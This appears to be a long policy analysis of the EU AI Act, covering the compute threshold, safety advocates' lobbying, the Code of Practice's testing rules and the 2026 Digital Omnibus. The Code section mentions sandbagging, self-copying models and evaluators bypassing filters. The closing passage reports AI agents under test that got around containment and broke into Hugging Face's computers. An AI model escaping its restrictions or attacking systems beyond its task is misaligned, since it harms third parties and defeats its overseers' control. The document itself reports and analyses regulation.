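Compute thresholds had entered the debate late, and negotiators considered values from 10^21 to 10^26. Kutterer credits the Centre for the Governance of AI with suggesting that the EU use compute to identify capable models. Her evidence is thin, since the paper she cites tracks how much compute developers had used over time. A prominent July 2023 paper on frontier regulation is a more direct source, because it gave 10^26 as an example of a simple cut-off. The US executive order on AI also set its reporting threshold at 10^26, as Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act* notes, so the number was already familiar when the Spanish draft used it.

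The drop to 10^25 made a real difference. To estimate training compute, one multiplies the operations the computers perform each second by the number of seconds they run. Suppose 10,000 chips each perform 1.5 × 10^14 useful operations a second for 80 days:

10,000 × 1.5 × 10^14 × 80 × 86,400 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25

That is just over the final threshold of 10^25. The same chips would have to run for more than two years to reach 10^26. The lower figure was roughly meant to cover the frontier models of the day, and Kutterer assumes that it covered GPT-4. Trilogues are secret, so it is hard to know who pushed for it. The negotiators settled on 10^25 although nobody had shown that danger begins there, and it happened to separate a few developers from the rest.

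Other provisions also changed between the Spanish draft and the final text. The draft required every provider of a general-purpose model to evaluate it. The final Act requires this only of providers of systemic-risk models, but adds adversarial testing. The number of business users had been a separate ground for classification and became one of several factors. The Commission can now change the threshold by delegated act, as Parliament preferred, whereas Spain had wanted a procedure that gave governments more control. The result looks like a bargain that put more models in the top class and reduced the obligations on providers of all others, though no public document shows that anyone traded one for the other.

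Smaller developers also gained from the exemption for open-source models. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) describes the exemption as largely excluding these models from the obligations. The exemption probably made the deal easier for France to accept.

Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed". Parliament did get binding duties on models, but it did not get two things it had wanted: risk management for all foundation models and the participation of outside experts in that process.

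### What the safety organisations did

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, opened a Brussels office with three staff in mid-2021, as discussion of the proposal was beginning. NEWS.am, summarizing a Politico report from late 2022, wrote that the institute had influenced some of the most contested parts of the Act, with Google and Microsoft on the losing side. Kai Zenner, who advised the centre-right member Axel Voss, called its people "rather pragmatic" and credited them with legal and technical expertise. His praise is decent evidence of access, because Voss was one of the members who objected to classing systems like ChatGPT as high-risk.

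The final text most clearly matches an advocate's request on manipulation. The Commission had proposed to ban only "subliminal" techniques. Mark Brakel, the institute's director of European policy, thought this left loopholes, and Tudorache pushed for a wider ban. The final Act also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but this is one of its prohibitions and is unrelated to its duties for frontier models.

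The evidence is weaker for the frontier duties. The Future of Life Institute's staff biography *Risto Uuk* says that the institute's head of European policy "contributed to shaping" the provisions on general-purpose AI and systemic risk. That may well be true, but it is the institute's own claim and isn't tied to a particular clause. Mazzini, who had no reason to flatter the institute, mentions its open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in AI development, as part of the alarm around the law. General-purpose AI had been on Parliament's agenda since the previous summer, so the letter can't have put it there, but it may have made members more willing to treat the models themselves as dangerous.

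The Future Society worked more quietly. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society*, drawn from the EU's lobbying register, lists three calls about the AI Act with the staff of European commissioners in the autumn of 2023. The first was on 6 October, shortly before the tiered approach became public, and the others were on 23 and 30 November, when the whole section on foundation models was in danger. The calls were very well timed for a group whose EU work amounted to two full-time posts. The register doesn't record what the group asked for or whether the calls had any influence. The institute provided €365,000 of The Future Society's 2023 budget of almost €2 million.

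The Act's preamble gives examples of systemic risk, such as weapons development and models that copy themselves. OpenAI had discussed much the same dangers in its March 2023 report on GPT-4, so an official drafting the preamble could have taken the examples from that report rather than from advocates.

Safety organisations were not the only ones asking for the Act to cover general-purpose AI. AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*, written by researchers concerned mainly with present harms, also argued that the risks could not be dealt with at the application stage alone. Some potential allies distrusted the safety argument. Corporate Europe Observatory thought that talk of existential risk helped the big companies by winning them political access and distracting from harms that AI was already causing.

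The same caution applies to the opponents, whose requests also resemble parts of the final text:

| Who asked | Request | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Ban more than subliminal manipulation | Yes |
| AI Now Institute | Regulate models throughout development, not only applications | Partly: duties on models, but not on research or prototypes before release |
| Microsoft | Remove references to independent experts | Yes |
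| Microsoft | Cover only the most capable models | Partly: lighter duties for the others |
| Google | Reject a special tier for advanced models | No |
| France, Germany and Italy | Codes of conduct in place of legal duties, no sanctions at first | Partly: binding duties, a code as one way to meet them, and fines only a year after the duties began |

Google lost on the point safety advocates cared about most, but Microsoft won on outside experts, which was probably the most damaging loss for safety advocates. Without a requirement for independent evaluation, a developer can largely evaluate its own models unless the Commission intervenes or a code includes stronger terms.

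### Whether low attention was necessary

Leicht writes that advocates played a substantial part in passing the Act. The public record shows that they had access at the right moments and that much of what they wanted became law, which is consistent with his claim but doesn't establish it. Some duties for general-purpose AI would likely have passed without them, since the Council had already included such duties before ChatGPT had any effect. Advocates are more likely to have mattered for the special class of very capable models, and for keeping it from being dropped in November, when the institute's co-founder Max Tegmark and other researchers campaigned publicly against the three governments. The negotiation was so close that a few people could plausibly have changed the outcome.

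His other claim, that this kind of law works best while few people are watching, fits 2021 and 2022 fairly well, when a three-person office could become an authority on a subject that hardly anyone else in Brussels followed. It doesn't fit 2023, when the duties took their final form. That year, ChatGPT drew wide attention to AI, chief executives toured European capitals, and the EU's three largest economies tried to remove the rules. Public attention produced much of the opposition, but it also gave Parliament a reason to insist on the rules. The US government also followed the negotiations and sent suggested edits. If some kind of quiet was essential to passing the rules, it was probably the absence of serious American threats.

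The timing would be harder to repeat. In 2023 advocates could add to a bill that the Commission had proposed for other reasons and that was already under negotiation. The technology had suddenly changed, and nobody wanted to reach the election without a law. For an entirely new duty, advocates would first have to persuade the Commission, which alone can propose EU legislation, so the 0.8 in the worked example looks too high for that case.

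## The Code of Practice for the most capable models

Article 55 sets no deadline in days for incident reports, doesn't require outside testers, and doesn't define how much risk is acceptable. The Act leaves these details to a code of practice, the instrument that France, Germany and Italy had wanted in place of legal duties. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began to apply. Its chapter on safety and security is quite precise about testing and reporting but lets each developer decide how much risk to accept.

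### Nine months of drafting

Thirteen independent experts drafted the code for the Commission. More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including developers, academics, rightsholders and campaign groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). One working group wrote the rules on transparency and copyright. Three others wrote the safety chapter, and their chairs and vice-chairs are named on it in Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). They included Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists to warn that AI could cause a catastrophe, and Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair who had co-written the 2022 forecast of the Brussels effect. In 2023 safety organisations had to ask politicians for the provisions they wanted, but now people who shared many of their concerns were writing the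 text.

Drafts of the code appeared in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). The experts were due to finish in May but missed that deadline by more than two months, as Technology's Legal Edge reports in *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Developers took part throughout, and OpenAI mentions "months of collective efforts" in an update to *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024).

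The final Code's safety chapter applies only to providers of systemic-risk models, as it did in the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025). The experts deliberately wrote it for a small group. In a statement published with the Code, the chairs and vice-chairs said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years, and asked the Commission to raise it or find a better test.

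The meaning of "systemic risk" was more contentious. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes considerable tension over whether the Code should concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal weight to others, such as threats to fundamental rights. The experts compromised by requiring developers to look for risks of both kinds, but developers will find it harder to avoid the four risks that every signatory has to assess. Those four are largely the ones that safety advocates worry about, and fundamental rights appear among them only under manipulation.

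They also recovered some of what Parliament had given up on independent experts in 2023, because the Code requires outside evaluators, with exceptions.

### One model from training to release

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the final text, which has ten commitments. To illustrate them, suppose that a Californian company that has signed the Code is training a model, M, and realises that the training will pass 10^25 operations. It hopes to release M in Europe 20 weeks later.

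The company has two weeks to notify the Commission. Within four weeks of doing so, and at least two weeks before release, it must approve a safety and security framework, which explains how the company identifies, assesses and reduces systemic risks. It must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

For each of the main risks, the framework has to define tiers based on what a model can do. For biological weapons, the company might choose these:

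- tier 1: the model is no more useful than a web search;
- tier 2: the model gives a biology student substantial help;
- tier 3: the model gives a trained virologist substantial help.

At least one tier must be beyond M's capabilities. The framework also describes the safeguards each tier requires, and gives the company's estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. These forecasts could be very useful to the AI Office, since few outsiders know what a developer is about to build.

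While M is still training, the company runs quick tests at points it has chosen in advance, for example each time the training compute doubles. It must complete a full assessment before the release. The assessment has to cover four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model makes an attack or accident much easier to cause, or much worse;
- loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
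- cyber offence: the model enables large, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation: the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

The company also has to look for other systemic risks to health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society. The Code lists factors to consider, such as a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested, automate AI research, or collude with other AI systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that several items on the list closely match the problems of AI agents, even though the chapter regulates models rather than the systems that companies build on them.

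For each risk, the company writes scenarios and tests M against them. Its testers need the version of M with the fewest safeguards, because a model's refusals reveal little about what it could do if someone removed them. The testers must try as hard as a realistic attacker would, and reduce the chance of sandbagging, where M deliberately performs badly in the test. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. The result can be a number or just a word such as "moderate".

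Independent evaluators must also test M, with adequate access and time. If the company searches early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified, it may continue without them but must treat the missing tests as extra uncertainty. The company can also skip independent testing if M is about as safe as a model that has already been through the process. This exemption has an odd gap, because any model released before the Code appeared can serve as the safe comparison without having been through the process, unless the company has reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

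Suppose the tests put M in tier 2 for biology when its safeguards are off. At that tier, the framework requires filters that block dangerous questions, but the outside evaluators bypass the filters in three days. The company may not release M until it judges the remaining risk acceptable, with a safety margin for faulty tests and for safeguards that fail later. It therefore retrains M to refuse such questions, strengthens the filters and repeats the assessment. It could also have offered M only to vetted customers.

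This is the strictest rule in the chapter, and the company applies it to itself. The company wrote the tiers, chose the margin and judged the result. The Code sets no common limit for all developers, so a careless company could declare tier 3 acceptable. It would have to justify this to the AI Office in writing, which is a real constraint if someone there reads the justification critically.

The security rules are more concrete. The company must protect M's weights at least against insiders and against a team of about ten professional hackers with several months, up to €1 million and no prior access. Insiders include AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's computers. The company has to prepare for a much stronger attacker, such as an intelligence service, only if it expects one. These rules don't apply if M is less capable than a model that anyone can download.

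The company must give the AI Office a model report by the day of the release. The report contains the company's reasons for thinking the risks acceptable, the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, test results with at least five random samples from each relevant test, any available reports by outside evaluators, and the company's plans for developing M over the next six months. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before M goes on sale. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it submits a shorter one at once. The public sees much less, because companies have to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks.

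After the release, the company must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to M, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and may not retaliate against them for what they publish. It normally has to update the model report at least every six months while M is among its most capable models. If M contributes to a serious incident, the company must send the AI Office a first report within a number of days that depends on the harm:

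- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights out;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

If criminals used a company's model to break into a bank, the company would have five days after learning of the model's involvement to submit an initial report. It could explain the root cause later, and its final report would be due within 60 days of resolving the incident.

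### The legal force of a voluntary code

Signing the Code is voluntary, but any company that places a systemic-risk model on the European market must obey Article 55. The Code is one way for a company to show that it complies. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. According to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, developers can use it until European standards come into effect.

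Legal commentators disagree slightly about how much protection a company gets from following the Code. *Regulating AI Agents* and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* both describe a "presumption of conformity", which would mean that the authorities assume a company complies unless they can show otherwise. The Act reserves that presumption for European harmonised standards. Samwald and colleagues are more careful, and write that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The Commission could therefore accept that a company had followed every step and still find that it broke the law, though it would be awkward to punish a company for doing what the Commission had approved.

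If a signatory breaks the Code, the Commission must still show a breach of the Act before imposing a fine, but the company will have lost its easiest defence. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a company that never signed must prove compliance by other means and may face closer scrutiny. Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. So although the Code is voluntary, a developer that wants to stay in Europe has a fairly strong reason to sign it.

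### Who signed

The Commission announced the first signatories on 1 August 2025. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 companies. By September 2026 the list was slightly shorter, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* named 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral AI.

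Anthropic said it was signing because the Code advances transparency, safety and accountability, principles it has "long championed". OpenAI made its signature conditional on the AI Board's approval. In the same announcement, *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, it launched a sales and investment programme for Europe and counted EU countries among its top markets for subscribers. This fits Bradford's market-size condition rather well.

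Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Outlook Business (2025), citing Reuters, reported that the company considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful. It has to show by other means that it meets its duties in those areas. Advocates can take some encouragement that xAI accepted the part of the Code that matters most to them. But its choice also suggests that it did not expect the safety chapter to be much of a burden.

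Meta refused to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. A year later Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, announced that the company would sign a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. This did not change Meta's position on the Code for general-purpose models. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are also missing from the Commission's list of signatories.

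The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code, according to Bertuzzi. Most of the leading American companies signed it anyway. This is only weak evidence against Leicht's prediction that developers would turn to Washington, because the Commission could not yet enforce the duties.

### Whether developers changed their practice

Developers had been doing much of what the Code requires for some time. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework, which describes how it evaluates and manages serious risks, in 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares the Code's measures with the published frameworks of major developers. The OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks it uses date from April and May 2025, before the Code was final. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues,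 2025) also compares the Code with what companies already did. A resemblance between the Code and a company's framework is therefore weak evidence that the Code influenced the company. Some of the influence went from Californian companies to the EU, since the Code defines "best practice" as what providers of these models accept as best.

A better test is to find something that the Code requires and that developers' frameworks lacked before it. Harmful manipulation is the best candidate.

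Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 22 September 2025, about ten weeks after the Code. The new version added a capability level for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, according to a blog post by Winsome Marketing that quotes the company's announcement. In the announcement, the company attributed the update to lessons from earlier versions and to evolving best practice in the field.

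Anthropic made its change later. The Frontier Compliance Framework it published in December 2025, to meet California's new law, SB 53, covered cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the risks of sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, the framework also covered harmful manipulation, according to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*. California's law is probably not the reason for the addition, since the version Anthropic wrote to meet that law didn't include manipulation.

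The link between the Code and company policy is clearest at OpenAI. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 it published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI 2026), which covers all four of the Code's specified risks, including manipulation. OpenAI presented it as an explanation of how its practices align with the Code and with California's law.

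Three competitors added the same risk within a year of the Code, and one named the Code as a reason for its document. The Code probably had something to do with this. But researchers and governments were worried about AI persuasion anyway, and Google might well have added the category without a European rule.

The change at OpenAI may also be smaller than it looks. The company says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of several laws, so it could mostly restate existing practice in legal terms. In *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), OpenAI describes its compliance as a continuation of work it had done for years. A company has reason to say this whether or not it is true, because it looks more responsible if it doesn't seem to have been coerced.

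Meta refused to sign the Code but has a published framework, so signing is evidently not what makes a developer write one. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) found no public framework in November 2025 for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba, which also had not signed. The Code had been published four months earlier and had not led them to publish one.

Where the Code did change a company's framework, the change probably applies worldwide. In Siegmann and Anderljung's comparison, a framework is mostly a fixed cost, and a company that ran separate risk procedures for Europe would pay for the same work twice. OpenAI uses one document for both the EU and California. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has made it easier for other companies to do the same. In August 2025 it released *Safety and Security Framework*, an example framework based mainly on the Code,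 and a later version (METR 2025) marks which passages come from the Code and which from SB 53. A company that tests a model for manipulation learns something about the model it sells everywhere, though any filters it then adds may cover only Europe.

The Code therefore has a de facto effect on what developers write down, and probably on what they test for. The effect is modest, and safety advocates would hardly pick manipulation as the risk they most wanted companies to add. They would care more about the requirements for outside evaluations before release, access to versions without safeguards, and prompt reporting of incidents. Developers describe most of this work in unredacted documents that go to the AI Office, so the Office can judge much better than the public whether the Code has changed it.

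## The Digital Omnibus and the pressure to weaken the AI Act

The safety duties for frontier models had applied for less than four months when the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus, is the first real evidence on the second step in the advocates' strategy, whether a duty survives revision once it is in EU law. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems by a year or more. It did not change the duties on systemic-risk models, but the Commission had not proposed changing them.

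### From the Draghi report to the Omnibus

Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and European Central Bank president, published a report on Europe's competitiveness in September 2024. It called for deep reform of the EU's digital laws, as Silicon Continent recounts. The Commission had asked for the report, so it could hardly dismiss the argument.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, a 2022 bill that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation in court. The Commission saw no prospect of agreement between national governments and Parliament. Axel Voss, who led Parliament's work on the bill, objected, but the Commission can withdraw a proposal without a vote until legislators adopt it.

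In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked the Commission in an open letter to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. They wanted the pause to cover general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. The Commission refused, and Articles 53 and 55 began to apply on schedule a month later.

Draghi asked for less than that, proposing in a September 2025 speech to suspend only the high-risk phase "until we better understand its drawbacks". Mazzini, who had drafted the Act, wanted to go much further and "undo what already applies".

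Critics had in mind cases like that of an American entrepreneur who was building software that adapts lessons to what each child doesn't yet know. He told the blog Silicon Continent that he would not sell it in Europe. The Act treats such software as high-risk because it evaluates pupils and steers their learning. It also bans software that infers pupils' emotions in order to respond to their frustration. These rules have nothing to do with biological weapons or loss of control.

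The Commission published its proposal for an omnibus, a single bill that amends several laws at once, on 19 November 2025. Parliament adopted its first amendments in March 2026, and negotiators expected a deal in late April. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that they missed that date because they disagreed about AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release. The abstentions are hard to interpret, since members could have thought the changes went too far or not far enough. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

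### What changed and what stayed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus's official text, runs to 41 pages, and most of them concern high-risk systems. These are its main effects:

| Effect | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed | High-risk systems for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | Rules apply from 2 December 2027, not 2 August 2026 |
| Delayed | High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | Rules apply from 2 August 2028, not 2 August 2027 |
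| Delayed | Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | Systems on sale before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 |
| Cut | AI literacy | Companies must support staff training but need not guarantee any level of knowledge |
| Cut | Machinery | Moves to the EU's machinery law, which must include similar requirements by August 2028 |
| Cut | AI as a "safety component" | Excludes AI used only for convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger people |
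| Cut | Paperwork | Simpler documentation for small companies, extended to somewhat larger ones |
| Kept | Duties on systemic-risk models | Same content, dates and fines |
| Kept | The eight original prohibitions | Still in force |
| Added | Sexual images without consent, and child sexual abuse material | Ban on AI systems that generate them, from 2 December 2026 |
| Added | Sensitive personal data | More companies may use it to detect bias, under strict conditions |
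| Strengthened | Suppliers of high-risk systems | Fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover for withholding required information or access |
| Strengthened | AI Office | Sole supervision of more AI systems, with inspections and daily penalties |

Parliament and the governments made the Commission's proposal stricter in several places. The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start once technical standards were ready, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as the latest possible start, but under the final law they start on those dates. The Commission also wanted to drop the literacy duty on companies altogether. Parliament and the governments also added the ban on sexual images.

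The delay will have lasting effects for high-risk systems. A system on the market before the rules apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, and selling one unit before that date exempts every later unit of the same type and model. A company that first sells a CV-sorting program in November 2027 can still sell the same program in 2030 without meeting the high-risk requirements, unless the customer is a public authority. The exemption will matter less for software that changes often. The rules are stricter for older general-purpose models, which must comply by August 2027 even if they are unchanged.

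The new ban on sexual images goes further in one respect than the duties on frontier models. It covers systems designed to make such images, but also general image generators if users can foreseeably make the images without much technical work and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must anticipate foreseeable attempts to get round them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies with general-purpose image and video tools to review their protections. A company that breaches the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

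Legislators thus banned the sale of systems without adequate safeguards against a particular misuse, whereas the Code lets developers decide how much weapons risk is acceptable. The recitals, which explain a law's purpose, refer to the spread of "nudification" apps. Legislators added a strict rule to a bill meant to simplify the Act because they could see the harm, much as they had added rules for models in 2023 because of ChatGPT.

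### The duties on systemic-risk models

The Omnibus changes only one paragraph, Article 56(6), of the rules for general-purpose models in Articles 51 to 56. It does not amend the threshold of 10^25 operations, the duty to notify the Commission, the transparency duties in Article 53 or the safety duties in Article 55. It also does not change Articles 88 to 94, on how the Commission supervises providers of these models, or Article 101, on fines.

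The Omnibus removes the Commission's power under Article 56(6) to approve a code of practice through an implementing act, a binding decision on how to apply a law, and give the code "general validity" across the EU. The loss is hard to measure because nobody had settled what general validity would mean for a company that refused to sign, such as Meta. It is probably small, because Article 55 binds Meta anyway and the Commission can still write its own common rules if it finds the Code inadequate. The Commission also now assesses codes by itself after consulting the AI Board, whereas the two previously assessed them together.

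The recital on this change states that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", which largely settles legal commentators' disagreement about how much protection a signatory gets.

The law's stated reason for the delays is that standards for high-risk systems were late, and so were the national authorities that had to supervise them. The frontier duties got through unchanged because neither problem affected frontier developers, who already had a Code to follow and a single supervisor, the AI Office. Their duties had also been in force since August 2025, so there was no approaching deadline to postpone.

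It probably helped that few European companies bear the cost. According to Fakti's *EU Has 18 Months to Catch Up with the US and China*, the EU's industrial AI envoy presented a report in November 2026 that counted 59 of the most advanced models from the United States, 35 from China and two from Europe (including Britain). A government that wants to help its manufacturers gains much more from changing the rules on machinery than from changing Article 55. Silicon Continent, by contrast, concludes from similar numbers that the Act will widen Europe's gap with the United States and China, but its examples come mostly from the high-risk rules and data protection law.

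The duties therefore survived a revision that mostly targeted other rules. That is good news for safety advocates, but it is weak evidence of whether the duties would survive an attempt by a large member state to remove them.

### More powers for the AI Office

The AI Office gained powers over AI systems, which the Act treats separately from models. GPT-6 Astra is a model, for example, and ChatGPT is a system that OpenAI builds on its models. The Omnibus makes the AI Office the only supervisor of systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the underlying model's developer, and of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise AI in some areas, including critical infrastructure, law enforcement and regulated products.

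Officials may now enter a company's premises in the EU to investigate such a system, copy records and question staff. They can order the company to give them access to the system and to preserve documents. If it refuses, they can impose a penalty for each day of delay, up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion a year, the maximum would be about

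€20 billion ÷ 365 × 0.05 ≈ €2.7 million a day

These powers would be more useful to safety advocates if they applied directly to models. The Omnibus did not add inspections to the articles on general-purpose models. Inspections are also limited to premises in the EU, while most frontier developers do their research in California. Officials may use what they collect only for the purposes of the AI Act, but those purposes include the duties on models, so an inspection of a chatbot could produce usable evidence about the model behind it. A company would very likely contest the use of that evidence in court.

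The Omnibus also requires the AI Office to have "adequate resources", but it doesn't guarantee any money, because the EU decides funding in its budget. The Office can recover the cost of an investigation from a company that has broken the rules on AI systems.

### Why the Act is hard to repeal

The Commission could withdraw the Liability Directive alone because it was still a proposal. Repealing the AI Act would require a proposal from the Commission, a majority in Parliament, and the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Four governments representing more than 35 per cent of the population can block a law. Germany, France and Italy, which opposed binding rules for models in 2023, together have about 47 per cent. They could block any new duty with the support of one other government, but would need at least 12 others to vote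 with them to remove an existing duty.

Silicon Continent adds some less formal obstacles. The EU's budget is only about 1 per cent of its members' national income, so officials and members of Parliament make their careers by passing laws rather than spending money. Dismantling a law they had negotiated line by line would mean admitting a mistake. The blog concluded in September 2025 that the EU had no mechanism to encourage self-correction. That was too pessimistic about the EU's ability to change course, and too reassuring for advocates who want to keep the AI Act intact. Repeal may be very hard, but amendment has been fairly quick. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and it was in force eight months later.

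Several groups also benefit from keeping the Act. It entitles European companies that build products on American models to information about those models. Certification bodies and law firms sell compliance work. Developers that have organised their procedures around the Code have already paid most of the fixed cost, and may prefer the Code to an unknown replacement. These groups would probably defend the Act as a whole, but most of them would lose little if the EU dropped only the duties on catastrophic risk.

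A government or company that wanted to weaken those duties wouldn't need to get them repealed. The Commission can raise the compute threshold by delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The experts who wrote the Code asked for a higher threshold, so raising it isn't necessarily an attempt to weaken the Act. But a threshold set too high could exempt some dangerous models from Article 55 without much public debate.

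### Whether the delay shows declining resolve

Leicht called the Act "repeatedly delayed" even before the Omnibus passed, and the new dates look like a retreat. In less than two years, the Commission gave up the Liability Directive and legislators postponed the largest part of the Act days before it was due to apply. A company that had spent money to be ready by August 2026 gained little over a competitor that had waited, and companies will remember that when they decide how to prepare for the next deadline.

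Lawyers who advise on the Act mostly reject this reading. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) says it would be a mistake to treat the law as a broad pause. Legal 500 tells companies not to count on another extension, because the new dates are fixed and don't depend on standards. But law firms have an interest in telling clients they still have work to do, and the earlier deadline of 2 August 2026 was also fixed before it was postponed.

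The official reason for the delay is fairly convincing, because the standards were missing. But regulatory capacity is one of Bradford's conditions for the Brussels effect, and the missing standards are a failure of that capacity. Companies are unlikely to adopt a European rule worldwide if nobody can yet tell them how to comply with it in Europe. This applies only partly to frontier models, because the Code was published, though late.

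Legislators added a prohibition, gave the AI Office inspectors and let the fines for model providers start on time, which suggests that their resolve had not collapsed. They were much more willing to ease the burden on European manufacturers and employers than on the largest AI companies. That is close to the best result that advocates who care about frontier models could have expected from a bill about competitiveness.

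The duties will have to survive more than one revision, however. If they had a 0.9 chance of surviving each one, their chance of surviving four would be

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

This is slightly below the 0.7 in the worked example. The 0.7 now looks reasonable for the long run but too low for any single revision.

### The next round

AI was back on the agenda within four months, when EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of it in Dublin on 13 November 2026, according to The Brussels Times. They heard from Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral AI, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop modern AI and has warned that it could escape human control. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen spoke afterwards, mainly about investment. She said that "tech sovereignty" would require €500 billion or more and that 37 per cent of EU businesses had used AI in 2025. The leaders will discuss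 AI again on 5 February 2027.

On 30 November Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI and chairman of Siemens's supervisory board, presented a plan for using AI in sectors such as health care, transport, farming and manufacturing. He said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the US and China. According to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026), he asked for simpler rules, faster certification and more investment. He also wants to raise Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity from under 5 per cent to 15 per cent by 2030.

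Snabe's plan is only advice. Key4biz's *AI industriale, presentato il piano di Snabe per l'Europa* reports that a public consultation runs until 22 January 2027 and that his full report is due in March. The Commission will review progress the same month. StartupCafe's *UE analizează simplificarea normelor AI și alte propuneri* lists simpler rules as one of four ways to speed things up, alongside data sharing, certification of AI models and targeted funding.

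A plan for hospitals, farms and factories suggests that a second omnibus would again focus on the high-risk and product rules, since a maker of surgical robots has to meet those. But it would still carry some risk for the frontier duties. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that the Commission had proposed to amend two regulations, the AI Act and the EU's aviation safety law. Negotiators added a third, on machinery, to the final Omnibus. Once the Act is open for amendment, Parliament and the governments can change parts that the Commission meant to leave alone, so they could weaken Article 55 or strengthen it.

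## The Hugging Face incident and the limits of a product-safety law

In July 2026, after the Council approved the Omnibus but before it entered into force, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. Agents are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Most of the AI Act's duties begin when a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI never meant to sell the model behind most of the attack. The incident therefore bears on the last step in the advocates' strategy, preventing a catastrophe, because a duty can survive revision and spread abroad but still begin too late.

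### The attack

The agents targeted Hugging Face, an American company whose platform developers use to share models and data. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws. It had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other, but they got around both restrictions. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, also took part.

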